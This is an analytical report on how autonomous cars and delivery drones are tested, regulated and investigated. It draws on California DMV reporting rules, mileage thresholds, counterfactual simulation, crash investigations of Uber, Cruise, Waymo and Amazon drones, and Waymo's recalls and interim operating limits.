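California has replaced disengagement reports with counts of more specific events. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines them as follows:

- A *system failure* is a malfunction, in the automated driving system or another part of the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably performing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. It includes degraded performance. In testing, the company must report every case in which the operator took over in response to one.
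- A *vehicle immobilization* is a stop in an active traffic lane on a public road by a driverless vehicle that cannot continue. Someone has to retrieve it, or a person has to drive it, either at the scene or remotely.
- A *braking event* is a loss of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) through braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. It counts only in automated mode on public roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

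Companies also report their miles each month. Their reports on system failures have to include the time, the location to within about 11 metres, and a cause from a set list that includes weather, construction and other road users. For hard braking, a company has to name the kind of object that triggered it or state that the system recognized no object. This should make it easier to spot cars that brake when nothing is in the way, which can cause rear-end collisions. The definition of hard braking excludes hard stops on 25 mph residential streets.

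The California DMV dropped the old reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The industry had argued that the reports mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. The new rule also closes the gap between companies A and B by requiring companies to report every system failure, whatever their simulations predict.

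However, reporting now depends heavily on how companies interpret "malfunction". If an operator brakes because the car has misjudged a cyclist, nothing has broken, and a company could reasonably count the misjudgment as degraded performance or leave it out as a precautionary takeover. If companies read the definition narrowly, the state could miss the kind of problem that was most common in the 2021 analysis. Companies also report miles for each vehicle and type of permit, but not for each kind of road or weather, so the DMV can count failures in heavy rain without knowing how many miles the cars drove in it.

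### How much 50,000 miles can show

The 2026 rules also set minimum distances that a company must drive on public roads throughout the intended ODD. The figures in the table come from the testing rules and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Vehicle | With an operator, before driverless testing | Without an operator, before driverless service | Before expanding either permit |
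| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 50,000 miles | 50,000 miles | 25,000 miles |
| Low-speed vehicles (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000 miles | 500,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

Trucking companies may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states. An expansion can mean a new area, a new type of road or longer hours.

By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash rule out only crash rates above one in 16,700 miles. RAND's figure for human drivers works out to one reported crash in about 526,000 miles. A car could therefore complete the test without a crash and still plausibly crash up to about 32 times as often as human drivers. A car that crashed ten times as often as they do would have a 39% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash. For heavy trucks, a rate about three times the human one remains plausible after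 500,000 miles without a crash, if the same human figure applies to trucks.

The limits are even looser for particular conditions. If one mile in 10,000 runs beside a closed lane, as in the earlier invented example, a company that drives 50,000 miles covers only about five beside closed lanes. The mileage clause also doesn't require the miles to come from one version of the software.

The DMV didn't intend the thresholds as proof of safety. It based the figure for cars on the testing done by applicants it had already approved, and it writes that it "will not solely rely" on the minimum. Applicants also submit records of crashes, hard braking and failures, though the rules don't require testing to be free of them. They also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The 50,000 miles are mainly meant to expose common problems.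 If a car needs rescuing every 5,000 miles, its operators should see about ten cases over that distance, enough to show that it isn't ready.

The DMV can also move a company back a stage. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now limit a fleet's size, hours, roads or weather conditions, or require an operator in the car again. The November 2026 freeway ban was one such restriction.

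### Flight tests for delivery drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the M2, a small delivery drone made by Matternet, in September 2022. The FAA's criteria listed the conditions that the flight tests had to cover, including distance, weight, wind, temperature, battery capacity and the number of drones per pilot, and required testing in the worst combinations of them. The drone had to complete the tests without a failure that led to a loss of flight or control, an exit from its permitted area, or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery zone. Once a drone had begun the tests, Matternet had to report all of that drone's flights, so the company couldn't leave out the ones that went badly.

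California requires a set test distance without defining a passing result, while the FAA's criteria define a passing result but don't fix the number of flight hours. The FAA's criteria do more to show where a system starts to fail, because a company could meet California's mileage rule mostly in ordinary weather. But a flight record without failures has the same statistical limits as a driving record without them. A thousand flight hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above one in 333 hours, or about one in 2,000 deliveries if each takes ten minutes.

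Early US drone delivery services also had a kind of safety operator, an observer on the ground who watched for other aircraft so that the pilot could steer the drone away. The FAA later let some companies fly without these observers. When an observer gives an early warning, the company does not learn whether the drone would have avoided the other aircraft by itself.

### What would have happened without the operator

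When a safety operator takes over, the company learns that a person was worried, but not whether the car would have crashed. To estimate that, engineers use *counterfactual simulation*:

1. They load the recorded positions and speeds of everyone in the scene up to the moment of the takeover.
2. They let the driving software continue in the simulator as if the operator had done nothing.
3. They model how the other road users would have reacted, since the recording from then on shows their reactions to the operator.
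4. They check for contact and estimate how severe it would have been.

The simulated reactions of other drivers are the weakest part of the simulation. Suppose an automated car starts a left turn across the path of an oncoming car, and the operator stops it. The oncoming car was 30 metres from the point where their paths cross, travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), and the automated car would have needed three seconds to clear that point. If the simulated driver brakes at 6 m/s², the oncoming car stops 18.75 metres after the brakes go on. A driver who reacts within 0.75 seconds therefore stops in time. One who takes a full second hits the automated car at 15 mph, and one who takes 1.5 seconds hits it at 26 mph. The recording doesn't show how quickly the actual driver would have reacted, and a company that assumed quick reactions would classify the takeover as unnecessary.

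*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) covers 5,781 takeovers at more than 3 metres per second. The researchers could calculate the time to collision for 3,662 of them, and it fell below two seconds in only 142, or 4%. But they measured it during the five seconds after the driver had taken control, so the low figure may mean either that few situations were dangerous or that drivers recovered well from those that were. The researchers also reviewed 749 of the more extreme cases by hand. In 43% of these the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead, and 16% happened on sharp bends. These figures suggest which scenes engineers could simulate first.

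Simulation can help developers decide what to repair as well as what to report. *DRARL* (2025) sorted 2,843 disengagements and rebuilt typical cases in the CARLA simulator. It tested whether a program could identify the road user whose behaviour prompted the takeover, and recognize "casual" takeovers that had no such cause. Retraining a car on casual takeovers may teach it to avoid dangers that don't exist.

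Simulated outcomes can make up much of a safety record. Waymo published data on 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix in 2019 and 2020, nearly all with an operator. The data included 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 had happened and 29 came from simulations of what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. None was likely to have caused a severe injury. The 18 actual events were well under half the number expected if operators had not intervened.

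The natural way to check these predictions is to count contacts when the car has no operator. Waymo had driven 65,000 of its 6.1 million miles that way. At the overall rate of 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles, those miles should have produced about half a contact, too few to confirm or contradict the simulations. A useful check would have required many more driverless miles, with nobody in the driver's seat to intervene if the predictions were too optimistic.

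## What investigations of single accidents reveal

Unlike a takeover in testing, a collision leaves no doubt about whether the car would have crashed, and investigators work backwards from it to find the condition that the car couldn't handle. In the US, the investigators are the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not order them; NHTSA, which can demand a recall; and firms that the companies hire.

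### From a recording to a condition

An automated car leaves a better record of a crash than a human driver does. Its computers store what the cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) picked up, and often also how the software labelled each object and where it expected the object to go. Investigators use the record roughly as follows:

1. They put all the recordings on one clock that counts back from the impact.
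2. They compare the software's version of the scene with independent evidence, such as a security camera, and look for the earliest moment at which the two differ.
3. They replay the scene with one element changed, such as the speed, the software or the driver. If the collision disappears, that element mattered.
4. They check whether the developer had listed the condition as a risk, tested it or met it before.

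Replaying a crash rarely isolates a single cause, because a lower speed, better software or a more attentive operator might each have prevented it. Locating a failure boundary is a narrower task than assigning blame, because investigators need only find a condition that will recur and that a limit or a redesign can address.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs how the software detected and classified her.

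| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
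| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software predicted each object's movement from its label. It assigned vehicles and bicycles a path along their lane, and had no expected path for objects labelled "other". Whenever the label changed, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it never took account of her steady progress across the road. The right label might not have helped, because the software predicted that pedestrians would cross only near a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

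The car was travelling at about the 45 mph speed limit. At that speed it would cover 113 metres in 5.6 seconds, and by the braking formula given earlier it needed about 29 metres to stop on a dry road. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was 24 metres away and could no longer stop in time, but full braking then would have cut the impact speed to about 19 mph. Instead, the software delayed braking for a second, a feature Uber had added to prevent hard stops for false alarms. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

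Uber and Volvo each replayed the crash. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of its software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake about four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because developers who have just repaired a fault will make sure that the repair works on the accident that exposed it. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and Volvo simulated the crash with it on, in 20 versions that varied how the pedestrian moved. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Both results appear in the evidence behind NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

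People crossing mid-block are a common hazard. Streetsblog USA notes that pedestrians had crossed before at the crash site, 360 feet from the nearest crosswalk. In the terms of ISO 21448, the scenario was unknown only in that Uber's developers hadn't designed for it. After the crash, Uber changed the software and went back to two operators per car.

### What the car did after the first impact

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software then classified the event as a side impact, and the car started to pull over with the woman pinned between the wheels, according to Fortune (2024). It dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

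Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes a second-by-second reconstruction of the crash by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software didn't keep track of her. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

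Pulling over after a scrape is sensible, particularly in a city where stranded driverless cars had already become a nuisance. The rule of pulling over became dangerous only because a woman was under the car after the collision and the car had misjudged where she was. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues from this case that developers often rely on bringing the car to a safe resting place whenever something goes wrong, and that this fallback is inadequate when the car is wrong about its surroundings. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

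Cruise acknowledges that California's DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said this was partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event to officials, but transmission problems kept some of them from seeing the dragging, and Cruise's staff didn't point it out. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

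Whatever the intent, the omission removed the part of the event that showed the robotaxi's limitation. A regulator who knew only that a driver had thrown a pedestrian in front of the robotaxi, and that it had then stopped, would have had little reason to look for a defect in the robotaxi.

### Changing the driver or changing the speed

Waymo's crash in Santa Monica shows how much a replay's result depends on which element is changed. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and was driving away empty when a 9-year-old ran across the road in front of it. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her, and she had minor injuries. Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny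 after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

The comparison is plausible, because people react more slowly than computers. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s² from 17 mph, and the modelled human starts only about 0.3 seconds later than the car, the human would hit the child at 14 mph instead of 6. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

But Waymo's comparison appears to keep the speed fixed at 17 mph and change only the driver's reactions. Braking at a constant rate takes the same amount off the square of the speed in every metre, so the distance in which the Waymo car slowed from 17 mph to 6 would have been enough to stop a car travelling at √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. A car that braked just as hard from the same point at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. The NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet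 past the end of a 15 mph one. A slower car might still have hurt her, since she was running and could have run into it, and it would not have been in exactly the same place when she appeared.

NHTSA is examining whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time and how it behaved after the impact, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026). The findings may apply to an estimated 3,067 cars with the same generation of driving system.

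The accounts of the scene also changed as evidence came in. In NHTSA's opening document, the child runs out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the NTSB, which had footage from a school camera and the car, found that she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed in front of that car. The difference matters for a redesign because software can treat any tall parked vehicle as something that might hide a pedestrian, but a queue outside a school at 8:30 is also a sign that children are about to get out.

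Developers already knew that children near schools were a risk, so the open question is how cautiously the car should have driven. Neither agency's early documents identify a defect or a change to the cars' limits. In November 2026 The Straits Times still listed both investigations among the federal probes into Waymo.

### An officer the car could no longer see

On 8 May 2026, a police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection. The car was waiting at the line when passing traffic blocked its view of the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, it moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The collision led to Waymo's recall over hand signals. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* infers from Waymo's filing that the software did not retain the signal once the officer was out of view.

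Companies have to report crashes like this to NHTSA within days. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report of a May 2026 collision in Austin that is very probably the same one, although the published copy omits the day. In that report, Waymo wrote that its car stopped where police were directing traffic, "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection", and slowed to yield to a car that an officer had waved through. The narrative doesn't mention that an officer had told the Waymo to stop or that the car lost sight of that officer. A reader of the May report would have learned of a low-speed bump at a confusing intersection, but not these important details, which became public six months later.

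Police directing traffic were a known scenario. The UN's lane-keeping regulation suggests testing for them, and in January 2026 a Waymo in Los Angeles had slowed for an officer in the road even though its light was green, according to another crash report on Platform Aeronaut. The gap was the narrower case of an instruction that remains in force after the person who gave it disappears from view. A developer could tick off "responds to hand signals" and still miss this case, which illustrates how the known safe group in ISO 21448 can contain unknown unsafe scenarios if the descriptions are too broad.

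Waymo began sending out a software fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November. The recall covers all 4,488 cars in the fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Unlike in the cases involving floods and freeway construction zones, Waymo changed the software without restricting where the cars may drive.

In Tempe, San Francisco and Austin, the sensors detected the relevant person, but the software then lost information it already had. In Tempe it lost a woman's earlier positions, in San Francisco a woman's location after the impact, and in Austin a police officer's order. Three cases from three companies, two of which no longer run these systems, are too few to establish a general law. They still give testers a good reason to hide, relabel or interrupt things partway through a scene instead of only placing them in it.

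### Aircraft that shut down in the air

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other at the company's test site in Oregon. Their software shut off the motors at 217 and 183 feet because the lidar sensors had misread the altitude, according to DroneXL (2025), which relays Bloomberg's account of NTSB documents. It was raining lightly, and a software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain.

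FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* disputes that rain was the trigger, because the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Investigators can therefore be fairly sure of a mechanism, here a false altitude reading followed by a shutdown, while still doubting what set it off. Keeping the drones on the ground in wet weather would have done little unless rain was the trigger. Amazon later found that dust at its Phoenix-area operation could also disturb the readings. It paused its flights and changed the altitude sensing, and the FAA approved the changes on 12 March 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

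An earlier crash had a similar mechanism and a clearer trigger. In June 2019, a prototype passenger aircraft made by Aurora was coming in to land on autopilot in Virginia. Its designers had set the threshold for detecting the ground just above the accelerations they had measured on earlier flights, which in effect limited how much vibration the aircraft could safely fly in. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the vibration on this flight exceeded anything they had measured and crossed the threshold, so the autopilot switched to "ground" mode and slowed the rotors while the aircraft was still in the air.

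Sometimes engineers create the unusual conditions themselves. In February 2025 Amazon tested how an MK30 delivery drone would cope with an obstructed delivery by putting a cart in the delivery area and flying a second drone above the hovering MK30. The flight ended in a collision and substantial damage, but no injuries, according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Investigators did not have to reconstruct what was unusual about the scene, because the testers had written it down beforehand.

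### What one accident can establish

One accident is enough to prove that a failure region exists, but a success can't rule one out. If Waymo had claimed that its cars always follow an officer's signals, the collision in May would have disproved the claim, however many intersections the cars had handled correctly.

An investigation can also establish how a failure happened, and the same mechanism can cause failures in other situations. Once Uber's engineers knew that changing an object's label erased its history, they could expect trouble with anything that was hard for the software to label, not just a woman with a bicycle. From the mechanism, developers can work out which conditions to vary in a controlled trial. For the officer's signal, they could hide the officer for one, two and then ten seconds, and replace the officer with a road worker. They would learn far more from those runs than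 from waiting for another collision.

One accident cannot establish the size of the region or how often failures occur. If a fleet has one accident of a certain kind in 10 million miles, the 95% interval for the expected number of such accidents over that distance runs from 0.025 to 5.6. That corresponds to a rate between one in 395 million miles and one in 1.8 million. This 220-fold range assumes that someone chose the 10 million miles in advance. If the count stops at the accident because the accident drew attention, the estimated rate will tend to be too high.

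For its recall, Cruise had to estimate how often a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen. It estimated once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a wide range for a company with full access to its own data. An investigation could narrow the range by counting near misses with the same mechanism, or by estimating how often a person ends up on the ground beside a car, but both require data from outside the accident.

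The Santa Monica case is a partial exception because physics gives the speed below which the car could have stopped in time, about 15.9 mph for that child at that distance. The calculation doesn't show how often children run out at that distance, or what speed is right on a street without a school. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records show one earlier contact between a Waymo and a child, but two events are not much better than one for estimating a rate.

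Accident investigations cover only failures that did enough damage to prompt them. The same error usually happens more often without causing harm, and those harmless cases are better for judging how wide the range of conditions is in which the system fails.

### Hindsight

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the earlier warning signs look clearer than they were. Amazon's drone crashes led to an argument about this kind of hindsight. The older MK27 drone had two metal prongs as backup landing sensors, which the newer MK30 lacked. Bloomberg's sources thought the prongs would probably have kept the motors running. UAS Vision's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Prior to Drone Crashes* reports that an Amazon spokesperson called it "irresponsible" to assume that using one system instead of another would have prevented a past accident.

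Amazon has an obvious interest in this answer, but part of it is right. A new drone differs from the old one in many ways, so after any crash somebody can find a removed part that would have helped, and nobody lists the removed parts that would have made no difference. However, the sources' point doesn't depend on knowing about the crash. An engineer could have pointed out when Amazon removed the prongs that a contact sensor registering no ground would contradict a lidar reading of zero altitude. The fairer test is whether the people who approved the new design considered what would happen if the lidar was wrong. The public accounts don't cover this.

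This suggests giving more weight to evidence that existed before the accident. In Tempe, people were already crossing at that spot, and the NTSB identified two earlier cases in which Uber's cars may have failed to identify objects in the road. Both facts look like warnings even without hindsight. Uber's decision to cut operators from two to one, five months before the crash, is harder to judge. A second person might have been watching the road, but the company could also have run one-person cars for years without a death, and critics would then have had no accident to cite.

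### Accidents as products of organisations

The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash went beyond the software's labels and its missing rule for mid-block crossings. It gave the immediate cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, and Tempe police had found that she was watching a television show. The NTSB traced her inattention, and the lack of any safeguard against it, to Uber, whose Arizona programme had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety staff. Its recommendations were also mostly institutional. In a letter to NHTSA, the NTSB (2019) asked the agency to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing automated driving systems on public roads.

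*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) turned this approach into a general framework by re-analysing the public investigation reports on the Uber crash. The framework sorts sources of risk into five kinds: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people know and fail to know) and cultural. On this view, a technological flaw, such as one in the software, explains why a particular car failed on a particular night, and the other four kinds explain why a car with that flaw was on the road and why nothing caught it.

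Cruise fits the pattern, with 109 pages in the law firm's report on who knew what and 86 in the technical analysis, by Koopman's count. The consequences were mostly organisational too. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Luu, who condensed the law firm's report, thinks the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry and probably more open than at most large firms. If so, the problem lies more in the industry's habits than in Cruise itself, and dismissing nine executives wouldn't do much to fix it.

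Sometimes the human part of a system fails while the machine does the right thing. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. A test of the car's perception alone would find no fault in the stop. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unusual for people.

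There are two good objections to the organisational view. Almost any company has gaps in its safety planning, including many that never have a serious accident, so finding gaps after a crash proves little about their effect. To show that effect, an investigator would have to compare Uber with similar companies that had no crash, and single-accident reports don't do that. The second objection is that a fleet manager can't derive an operating boundary, such as a maximum speed, from a finding of "weak safety culture".

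Still, a technical repair addresses only the condition that the accident exposed, and a company that did not account for people crossing mid-block had probably overlooked other things. Investigators can use the recording of the Tempe crash to test new software, but they cannot test what would have happened if the company had already had a safety department for three years. Claims about the organisation therefore depend on judgment.

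The company's role also affects what investigators can learn, because it usually holds the recordings and sometimes pays for the report. Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024), a law professor who writes on automated driving, observes that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length, with quotations, but contains nothing about General Motors'. Macrae's five categories came from one crash, so they show that these sources of risk exist, but not how much each contributes elsewhere. But Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, has since applied and extended them to AI in healthcare.

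## Repeated incidents, recalls and the redrawing of limits

Investigators had a single event to study in each of the Tempe, San Francisco and Austin collisions. Between August 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed four recalls with NHTSA over mistakes that its cars made more than once. The details of the last one come from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and most of the others from Waymo's own filings.

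| | School buses (25E084) | Flooded roads (26E026) | Freeway construction (26E035) | Closed freeway lanes (26E086) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | From 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April, 19 April and 18 May 2026 | 1 October to 9 November 2026 |
| Incidents | 12 citations tied to this fault | 1 | 6 in Phoenix, 7 in the Bay Area | 8 by 6 November |
| Mechanism | Car calculated that it was blocking a bus and drove on | Car detected water and slowed but didn't stop | Cars missed ramp-closure signs (Phoenix) or drove between cones (Bay Area) | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving |
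| Interim limit | None | No driving where and when faster roads were likely to flood | Freeway driving restricted in April and again in May | No freeway driving in any city |
| Fix | Update, 5–17 November 2025 | In development when Waymo filed in May | Update, 16–29 June 2026; freeway driving from 25 June | In development |
| Recurrence | Further violations, now under a federal query | Cars entered flooded streets in May | The closed-lane incidents of the autumn | 3 more on 9 November |

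### A fault that arrived with a software update

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. Waymo told NHTSA that the feature caused this problem only after the release of 20 August 2025, which introduced a new way of predicting what other road users will do. Together, the existing feature and the new prediction method could lead a car that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

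The release reached the fleet broadly in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo detected this through field monitoring and later identified it as the first known event of its kind. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often and traced the cause. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and every car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event.

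NHTSA opened an investigation in October after an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding 2 million a week, and concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high". If bystanders film and publish one such event in 20, one published video suggests about 20 events. The agency's conclusion was right, but most of those 100 million miles were irrelevant because, by Waymo's account, the fault had existed for only weeks. The number of school buses the cars had encountered since the new software release would have been a better guide.

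The Austin school district had better data, because its buses carry cameras. By 20 November it had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the update, which Waymo was still sending out, but that can't explain the later cases. The district counted a 20th violation by 1 December, and Education Week (2026) put the total at 23 in January.

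In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents under review happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. But the fault was widespread for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks followed. If 20 incidents had happened in the first period and 25 in the second, the rate would have dropped from 2.2 a week to 0.7. NHTSA could therefore find that the update helped but did not fully fix the problem.

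Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, although few school buses were running during the summer.

### Why a fix can leave the same behaviour in place

A car can pass a stopped school bus for several unrelated reasons. When the Atlanta video came out, Waymo said the car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. Two months later, the company filed the explanation about priority vehicles. In the January 2026 case in Austin, a remote assistant made the mistake. Changing the software so that it no longer prioritizes moving out of the way would not help when the stop sign is hidden or a remote assistant makes a mistake.

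The citation counts also suggest more than one cause. Waymo tied 12 citations across all its cities to the priority-vehicle fault, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). At least eight of Austin's citations therefore had another cause, or one that Waymo hadn't established.

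Suppose a fleet has 100 incidents of one kind in a year, 60 from mechanism A, 25 from B and 15 from C. Engineers repair A completely, and the next year the fleet drives twice as many trips. If B and C still occur at the same rate per trip, they will cause 80 incidents. The repair will seem to the public to have barely worked, even though it eliminated A. The number of incidents per trip for each mechanism would show that the repair worked, but outsiders usually know only the total.

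The same thing happened on freeways, where Waymo's cars began carrying riders in November 2025. Waymo dates the construction-zone defect to March 2022, so the weakness could go unnoticed until the company extended its operating boundary to freeways.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it told NHTSA were "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed these events to the cars failing to recognize the construction zone, treating the cones as less of a danger than something else nearby, or both. Knowing which ramps are closed is little help to a car that is already on the freeway and misjudges the cones in this way.

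The June update was broader. Waymo told NHTSA that the new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Slowing down is the most useful of these changes against undiscovered causes, because it reduces the harm however the car got into the zone. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 25 mph. But the car slows only if the software detects that it may be in a construction zone.

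Waymo's June update improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only where the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. That limit probably mattered on 6 November 2026, when a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding traffic back so that debris could be cleared. As far as public accounts show, there was no construction zone there.

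It is less clear whether the closed-lane incidents of October and November had the same causes as those in the spring. The Straits Times reports that Waymo describes them only as unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. The November recall also covers sixth-generation cars. In June only fifth-generation cars could drive on freeways without a human driver, so some of the new incidents may have involved cars that the earlier repair didn't cover.

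### How widely to draw a limit around one event

On 20 April, floodwater swept away a Waymo car in San Antonio during extreme weather, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo then had to decide which other situations were similar enough to avoid. It could have avoided only that road, all fast roads that flood, heavy rain or any rain.

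| Limit | Trips lost per week | Flood encounters avoided, out of 100 | Trips lost per additional encounter avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close the one road | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Close fast roads that flood, during heavy rain | 2,000 | 75 | 27 |
| Stop all service in heavy rain | 20,000 | 95 | 900 |
| Stop all service in any rain | 100,000 | 99 | 20,000 |

Closing the one road hardly restricts the fleet but leaves it almost as exposed, because the next flood will probably be somewhere else. The second limit is far more efficient than the third if the engineers are right that speed matters. If the car would also have driven into water on a 25 mph street, the true figure in the second row might be 40 instead of 75.

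Waymo told NHTSA that the defect affected "higher speed roadways", and it limited its cars' operation to exclude times and places where they were more likely to meet a flooded one. The event also led the company to review similar situations involving high speeds and impassable floods, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

In May, however, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. If those were slow streets, Waymo had drawn the limit too narrowly. If they were fast ones, the limit was in the right place, but the weather controls and maps did not keep the cars within it. Either way, the result was closer to the third row, as it was again when Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during the November storms.

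A narrow limit therefore depends on a theory of why the failure happened, and that theory is weakest right after the event. This is a good reason to start with a wide limit and relax it one condition at a time. Engineers could stage the San Antonio flood on a test track at 25, 35 and 45 mph, then with shallower water, then at night, and reopen roads as the results allowed. But cars that avoid floods produce no new evidence about how they handle them. Waymo's interim limit protected riders without showing whether the cars had improved, and NHTSA required the company to amend its filing to describe the actual remedy.

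Waymo's freeway restrictions widened with each round. After Phoenix, it restricted freeway driving only until it had measures to deal with closures. After the Bay Area events, it kept its cars off freeways until it had identified the root causes. The filing dates their return to freeways to 25 June, while Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says it started in Phoenix on 29 July. Driverless trips may have resumed in June and paid rides in July, but neither source explains the difference.

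Waymo set no interim limit on driving around school buses. Austin's school district asked it to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., more than eight hours a day including both rush hours, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models* (2025). On 24 November an NHTSA official wrote to ask whether the company had complied or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district's spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused.

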